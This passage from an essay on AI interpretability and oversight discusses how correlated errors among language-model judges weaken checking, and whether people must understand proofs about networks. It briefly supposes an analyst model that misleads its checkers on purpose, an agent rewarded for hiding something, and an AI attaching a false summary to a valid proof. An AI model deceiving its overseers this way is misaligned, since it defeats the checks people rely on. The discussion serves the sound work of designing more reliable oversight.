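Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, two checkers with this correlation that each miss 10% of errors would both miss the same 4.5% or so.

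Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of votes. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, this is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, their errors became slightly more correlated.

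The people who supplied the right answers often disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable. But the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. People's errors are correlated too, though less strongly. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

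*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation for forecasts. The errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of people. Some correlation is unavoidable, since every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is approximate.

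Better models don't seem to solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It also reports that models acting as judges favour models that make mistakes like their own. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Such a judge could approve an agent's mistaken explanation because it would have made the same mistake.

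### Making checkers more independent

Checkers can differ in their developer, training data, methods and access to information. Using a model from another developer is the simplest change, but it seems to help only a little. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same developer agreed on their errors about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers.

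Models' outputs may be a better guide to their independence. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file-compression program to compare 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts. Such a program saves more space on two texts together if they share patterns. They then measured how much more often than chance the models made the same errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. This excess was 48% lower among the least similar pairs than among the most similar. Whether two models' answers had similar meanings made almost no difference. The link is fairly weak for any one pair, so it could help someone choose among candidates but couldn't be used to show that two models are independent.

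The effect of training data is harder to isolate, because developers seldom publish what they train on. For interpretability, it would help to choose a checker whose training data ends before the first analysis appeared, so that it can't have memorised the answer. This rules out current models as checkers for the indirect-object circuit, but not for a newly discovered circuit.

A larger change is to use a method that doesn't rely on a language model's judgment. A neural network verifier, a new patching experiment or a person who tests predictions can all fail, but probably on different cases. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) looks for a check of this kind to add to a panel of models, and warns that an average measure of independence can hide the check's value, which may be concentrated in a few cases. An extra vote matters most when the panel is almost evenly divided. For example, one system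 calls a logic solver when five models split three to two. But a system that calls the solver only then will never catch an error on which all five models agree. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses those errors by measuring how often panels jointly accept false factual claims and checking the riskiest acceptances against evidence.

Checkers can also differ in what they have access to. MechEvalAgent's replicator didn't see the original report, so it couldn't copy it, but the model's own habits and memorized facts could still affect its results. A researcher could make memorized facts about a circuit less useful by renumbering the heads within each layer. The network would compute the same outputs, because it adds up the heads' contributions, but a model that repeated "9.9" from the published paper would name the wrong head. A second checker could work only from the network's behaviour, without access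 to the first checker's activations or experiments. An analyst model might also mislead on purpose, so its checkers shouldn't rely on experiments it chose or results it supplied.

People can measure whether any of this worked by planting known errors in a set of explanations, much as they plant known mechanisms in networks to build benchmarks. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of 200 planted errors, and 11 of those misses are shared. Then p is 0.1, the joint miss rate is 5.5%, and ρ is 0.5. If they shared no misses, the joint miss rate for errors of that kind would be below about 1.5% by the 3/n rule.

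## Whether understanding requires an explanation a person can survey

People can have excellent reasons to believe a claim about a network, such as agreement among independent checkers, and still have no idea why it is true. What they lack depends on their goal, which may be to know that the claim is true, to predict and control what the network does, or to understand why it behaves as it does. Philosophers and interpretability researchers disagree about whether anyone needs to understand why, and whether a machine could do so on people's behalf.

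### A proof that takes a thousand lifetimes to read

Suppose a company writes a formal definition of a dangerous answer. An AI system then proves that the company's language model never gives such an answer to any prompt of up to 50 tokens, and a flawless checker accepts the proof. A person reading one line per minute could read about 4.8 million lines in a 40-year career, so a proof of five billion lines would take about a thousand careers to read.

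The company's engineers now know that the theorem is true, but they can predict only that the model's answers won't meet the definition. The model could refuse, change the subject or produce nonsense. The engineers also gain little control over the model. If it refuses too many harmless questions, they can't tell from the theorem which weights they could change without losing the guarantee.

People can also have control without the guarantee. A researcher might discover by trial and error that adding a direction to the model's activations makes it refuse. She could then turn refusals on and off without knowing why this works or whether there are exceptions. Prediction alone doesn't require an explanation, because anyone with the weights can run the model on a prompt and see how it answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox that researchers can measure and alter everything in a network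 exactly and still not understand it.

Someone can also grasp a mechanism without a guarantee about the model's behavior. A person who has learned the indirect-object circuit can see why GPT-2 small usually answers "Mary", but can't rule out that the model fails on some sentences.

*On the Roles of Proof in Mathematics* (Auslander, 2008) quotes the mathematician John Franks asking who would be satisfied if God announced that the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, was true but withheld the proof. Auslander asks the same question with a computer making the announcement. Most mathematicians would want the proof. But someone deciding whether to release a language model might be satisfied with a similar announcement about the model, because they mainly want to know whether it gives dangerous answers. So the value of a proof nobody has read depends on what people want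 to do next.

### Intelligibility

De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) distinguish explanation from understanding. A theory can explain a phenomenon even if nobody is thinking about it, but understanding has to involve a "cognizing subject", typically a scientist. By this standard, the five-billion-line proof might explain why the model is safe without anyone understanding why.

Henk de Regt has developed the best-known account of what such a subject needs. A review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out its central notion, intelligibility, which is the value that scientists attach to the qualities of a theory that make it easier to use. De Regt offers one test for the quantitative physical sciences, under which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact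 calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as fast-moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, without working out by how much.

The explanation of the indirect-object circuit passes this test. Someone who knows that the model discards the repeated name can predict that repeating the other name will cause it to make errors. The five-billion-line proof fails because nobody can learn anything from it beyond its conclusion. Running the model also fails because it is an exact calculation, which the test rules out.

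Whether a theory is intelligible depends on who is using it. De Regt and Dieks (2002) argue in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that a theory's intelligibility can change over time. A proof that nobody can use today might therefore become intelligible to people with better training or tools.

The most serious objection is that an explanation can be easy to use and still be wrong. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, treats intelligibility rather than truth as the crucial condition for understanding, so idealised and even fictional models can provide it. De Regt also requires an explanation to be consistent and to fit the evidence, but a reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that a plausible story made up to fit the known facts could meet these conditions too.

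People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain how the devices worked. That year the philosopher J. D. Trout argued that a sense of understanding often comes from overconfidence and hindsight. In *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2022), Trout says De Regt misinterpreted him as dismissing understanding as irrelevant to knowledge.

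De Regt can reply that intelligibility is an ability, not a feeling, so others can test it by asking for predictions. This reply answers Trout's worry better than it answers the worry about just-so stories. Someone who believes that a feature fires on the word "stop" can make quick and mostly correct predictions, even if the feature fires only after "don't" or "won't". An intelligible explanation of a network therefore still has to pass faithfulness tests.

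### What a proof carries besides its conclusion

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Rav argues that mathematical knowledge lies mainly in proofs, which contain far more than the theorems that summarise them. He imagines a computer called PYTHIAGORA that immediately reports whether any given mathematical statement is true. If proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians could stop writing them and use the machine instead.

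Rav thinks they would lose a great deal. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but attempts have produced methods that mathematicians use on other problems. An immediate "true" from PYTHIAGORA would have provided none of those methods. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, adds that mathematicians often look for new proofs of known theorems. A new proof may remove an unnecessary assumption, connect two fields or show why a puzzling result holds.

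The same can be true of proofs about networks. In Gross and colleagues' work on finding the largest number, the refinement that doubled one guarantee required knowing which number each term mainly depended on. Someone who understood this refinement could look for the same pattern in another network. The company's engineers would not learn a method like this from their certificate, and would need another enormous proof for their next model.

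However, the AI system that wrote the first proof might reuse its methods in the second. Rav's argument shows that a proof is worth more than its conclusion, but not that the beneficiary has to be a person. Enayat notes that AI systems, unlike PYTHIAGORA, can also supply the proofs, and that people may learn useful constructions from those proofs. He still expects certified proofs to become abundant while human understanding falls behind.

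### A human standard that a machine applies

*Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, calls the goal of understanding a network's inner workings "inherently human-centric" because people should end up understanding the network better, whatever tools researchers use. The paper then replaces human judges with a program.

In the original task, people look at a set of images that strongly activate a unit of a vision network and a set that weakly activate it, then guess which of two new images activates it more. The program makes the same choice by measuring how similar the new images are to each set. For 767 units that people had already judged, its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. Random variation in the human answers limited the possible correlation to about 0.82.

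The team tested the program on new cases by showing 236 people units that the program had rated especially easy or hard, and the people's results matched the ratings. The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which the team estimates would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. So people can set the standard for an explanation without applying it themselves every time.

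But the score measures only how well someone could tell strongly activating images from weakly activating ones. It doesn't show whether the unit affects the network's output, or how the unit behaves on images in between. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that better image classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. If this holds for other kinds of network, a human-centred goal will become harder to reach as models improve.

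### Choosing the definition and responding to surprises

People also have a practical reason to want to understand how a network works. Suppose that two years after the company obtains its proof, chemists discover a poison that the company's definition of a dangerous answer doesn't cover. The theorem is still true, but no one can tell from it whether the model will help someone make the poison.

Engineers who knew the mechanism could make an informed guess. If the model refuses whenever it represents a request as likely to cause serious harm, it will probably refuse here too, but if it compares requests with a list of known poisons, it probably won't.

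It seems the company only has to extend the definition and ask for another proof. Writing a good definition requires knowledge of poisons rather than attention heads. So people would have to survey the statement being proved, but not necessarily the network's workings.

But someone must first notice that the definition is incomplete. If the engineers had learned that the model relied on a list, they would have seen the problem before the new poison appeared. An AI system could also warn them, but they would then depend on it to recognise what matters to them, which is a greater responsibility than proving a theorem they wrote.

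### Trusting processes nobody can follow

Scientists already rely on calculations that no one can follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the parts of it that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Many computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, and so is a proof that would take a thousand lifetimes to read.

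Humphreys thinks that human abilities no longer set the limits of scientific knowledge. If he is right, requiring every explanation to be one a person can survey would be as arbitrary as limiting astronomy to what the naked eye can see.

Tymoczko concluded from the four-colour proof that trusting a computer makes mathematics partly experimental. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek ask instead what makes such trust reasonable. Their answer is computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for reliability, and each has a counterpart for an AI agent that explains neural networks.

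| Source of evidence | For a simulation | For an agent that explains networks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The program solves its equations correctly, and the results match measurements | The agent's tools work, and it finds mechanisms that researchers have planted |
| Robustness analysis | Different models of the same system give similar results | Changing the prompts or the random seed leaves the explanation intact |
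| History of successes and failures | Earlier simulations of this kind worked | The agent's earlier explanations passed later tests |
| Expert knowledge | Specialists judge the model and its assumptions | Interpretability researchers judge the methods |

The main objection is that an agent's record on some networks may not apply to others. Suppose an agent has explained 1,000 small networks without a known mistake. By the 3/n rule, its error rate on similar networks is probably below 0.3%. This doesn't establish how often it errs on a network a million times larger, or on one whose training rewarded it for hiding something.

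A reliabilist can reply that people face the same problem when they trust a human expert with a new kind of case, and that testing the agent on harder planted mechanisms would help. This reply is fair for large networks but less convincing for deceptive ones, because researchers can plant only the kinds of deception they have thought of.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability researchers should base their beliefs on the content of an explanation, and that a track record is not enough. They compare a model that predicts without explaining to an oracle, which people can believe only because of outside evidence such as its past successes.

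The certificate in the thought experiment doesn't fit either description. The checker examines the content of every step, so the reliability of the system that wrote the proof doesn't matter. But people trust the checker partly because of its track record. They are justified in believing the result without understanding the proof.

### Algorithmic understanding

Most interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that people can grasp. ARC instead wants a full understanding that an algorithm can use, and expects many networks to contain mathematical structures too complex for people to understand fully. It distinguishes finding the reason for a network's average output, even a reason no person could read, from merely inferring from samples that such a reason exists.

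ARC can argue that even an explanation no person can understand should let an algorithm estimate a network's behaviour at least as accurately as sampling with the same computation, which the algorithm couldn't otherwise do. That would answer the natural objection that replacing an incomprehensible network with an equally incomprehensible explanation gains nothing. Using an explanation this way resembles de Regt's idea that understanding is the ability to use a theory, although his test excludes exact calculations, which the algorithm performs.

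Whether the algorithm "understands" depends partly on what the word means. People who think understanding requires a conscious subject can call this ability something else without making the algorithm's estimates any less accurate. It is more important whether the algorithm can do everything people wanted understanding for. It could estimate how often the company's model gives dangerous answers, but it couldn't decide which answers to count as dangerous.

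Aiming for human understanding can also mislead researchers. If they keep the methods whose results look sensible to them, they will favour methods that find simple mechanisms, and may overlook the complicated ones that matter most for safety. For example, in its partial analysis of a network with 16 hidden neurons, ARC could explain five. A paper about those five would have been easy to read but would have left out much of what determines how often the network fails.

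Someone who values human understanding can still test an explanation for faithfulness before asking whether people can read it. If no readable explanation passes, researchers should report that instead of settling for a readable account that is false.

### Explanatory virtues

Researchers need a way to choose between explanations without relying on intuition. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with the incompatible explanations that earlier researchers gave for networks that combine reorderings. It proposes comparing explanations by their explanatory virtues, the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It distinguishes these from explanatory values, the properties that researchers happen to prize. The table lists the main virtues.

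| Virtue | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the observed data are if the explanation is right |
| Precision | How narrowly the explanation limits the data to expect |
| Co-explanation | How much better it predicts the observations together than separately |
| Unification | How much co-explanation to expect if it is right |
| Fruitfulness | How probable it makes new data that its inventors didn't have |
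| Simplicity | How few things it assumes, how short its description is, or how short a program could produce it |
| Being hard to vary | Whether every small change makes it worse |
| Lawfulness | Whether it appeals to general principles about networks |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations to be consistent and falsifiable. They define most of the virtues mathematically, so a program could in principle calculate them. One virtue, co-explanation, measures how much more probable an explanation makes the observations together than they would be if they were independent. Suppose that two neurons each fire on about half of all texts, and that they agree on all ten test texts. One explanation treats the neurons as unrelated, and another says that both respond to the same property. Both explanations give each separate observation a probability of 1/2, but the ten pairs together have a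 probability of 1/2²⁰ under the first and 1/2¹⁰ under the second. The second explanation therefore has a co-explanation of 10 bits, and the first has none.

An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Suppose someone adds an exception to an explanation. The exception takes 12 bits to state but improves the fit by only 5, so the explanation's total score falls by 7 bits. If every nearby change also lowers the score, the explanation is hard to vary. This test helps identify just-so stories, because their inventors can usually swap one detail for another without worsening the fit. An explanation that passes the test could still be false, since the test compares it only with similar explanations.

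Human judgement is still necessary, because the virtues of an explanation can conflict. An account with one huge component assumes fewer things than an account with three simple ones, but its description could be longer. The length of a description also depends on background knowledge. "This is an induction head" is a short description for someone who already knows the term. An algorithm with different background knowledge might find another explanation shorter, and both explanations could be correct.

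### Compression and the length that counts

Daniel Wilkenfeld argued in 2019 that understanding is closely related to compression. On his account, people understand a set of observations if they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that good explanations compress, but object that a zip file doesn't necessarily provide more understanding than the original file. They conclude that explanations are the kind of compression that helps people understand. This is circular unless there is another way to recognise that kind of compression. One possible test is whether someone can answer questions directly from the short description. People can see from the pendulum's equation how a longer string affects the swing,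 but they can't learn anything from a zip file until they unpack it.

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation of a network should be shorter than. Some say it should be shorter than the network's weights, because the weights already determine everything the network does, so a longer explanation seems to gain nothing. Others say it only needs to be shorter than the full trace of the network's calculations on all the data. They argue that the weights may be short but don't show what the network does until someone runs it, and an explanation should save that work.

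A proof can compress the trace of a network's computation a great deal without compressing its weights at all. Gross and colleagues' networks for finding the largest of four numbers have about 8,300 weights each. Their cubic proof takes about 34 million operations, or about 4,000 for every weight, but producing the full trace by running a network on every sequence takes far more.

The trace seems the better comparison for a guarantee, since it measures the work that the guarantee saves. It also fits Gross and colleagues' finding that shorter proofs tend to use more understanding of the network. But it implies that the proof in the thought experiment could contain an enormous amount of understanding, in the compression sense, even though no person has any of it. If the company's model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ prompts of 50 tokens, and a proof of five billion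 lines is tiny compared with the trace of running the model on all of them.

### Dividing the work among people and machines

A thousand people dividing the work could read the company's proof in one career. But if none of them knew how the parts fitted together, it would be odd to say that the group understood why the model was safe.

Groups sometimes know more than any of their members. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom couldn't have carried out or checked their colleagues' parts of the work. Unlike the thousand readers, the specialists on such a team understand their own parts and can explain how their results support the conclusion.

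An AI system could do some of this work. An engineer might ask it what would happen if she removed a group of attention heads, and get an answer with a certificate short enough to check in a second. She and the system could then predict and control the model without anyone surveying the whole proof. This would give people much of the practical benefit of understanding, as long as they asked the right questions.

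But knowing what to ask is part of understanding. An engineer with no idea how the model recognises danger might never ask about a list of poisons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi fear that, by default, people will live in a world built on knowledge that only machines have. More accurate answers wouldn't be enough to solve this, because people would still need some overall picture of the model to know when an answer should worry them.

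### Readable summaries over a checked base

A layered explanation could provide that picture. Its top layer is a summary short enough for a person to survey, and its lower layers are more detailed explanations that programs check. Wu and colleagues' work on reorderings has this structure. Their idealised network gives the reader a simplified picture, and their program calculates a limit on how much the simplification could matter.

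Readers could also stop at the layer of the explanation that suits their purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. A rough account may be enough to adjust how often a model refuses, but guaranteeing that it never gives a dangerous answer requires much more detail.

The summary may have nothing to do with the base. The company's AI system could produce a valid proof and claim in an attached note that the model recognises harmful intentions. If the model instead relied on a list of poisons, the note would be false, though the theorem could still be true. A reader might trust the note because the checker had accepted the proof, even though the checker never tested the note.

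Each important sentence in the summary therefore needs its own test. For example, the engineers could turn the note into the claim that the model still refuses when they replace a poison's name with a description of what it does. Turning a sentence into a formal claim creates a specification gap, but each sentence is short enough for people to notice if the formal version leaves something out.

There may also be no good summary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that low-level explanations may be difficult or impossible to turn into higher-level ones. A layered explanation is worth attempting because people need to survey only the parts they use, but it can work only if the network's behaviour has a description that is both short and faithful.

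### Teaching a machine's concepts to grandmasters

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concepts" to mean concepts that matter to a model's behaviour but that people can't understand, however well someone explains them. The weak form of their conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism, is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of intelligent systems of a suitable kind. The strong form is that people can understand all of it, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids. They don't argue for either form, but they think interpretability depends on at least the weak one.

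The best evidence so far comes from chess. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people didn't already have. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

The team compared sequences of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had rejected. They searched for directions in its activations that distinguished the two, and treated each direction as a possible concept. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if the weaker network got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind. They also filtered out concepts that human games already expressed well.

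Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated a few of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set, though some improved much more than others.

This suggests that people can acquire some knowledge that previously existed only in a machine. The evidence is limited because the study had only four participants, showed each of them few positions, and had no comparison group. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from learning to expect unusual moves in general. The team had also selected concepts that another network could learn, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

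The grandmasters learned from examples, not from written definitions. Their better choices show that they improved at predicting AlphaZero's moves, and perhaps that they grasped why those moves are good, but they may not have been able to state the concepts. Someone inspecting a language model's concept of danger would need more than this, because other people have to be able to check what the inspector has learned. Chess also made the learning easier to test, since the team could compare each choice with AlphaZero's move and had good reason to think that move was strong. Nobody has a comparable standard for most of the concepts in a language model.
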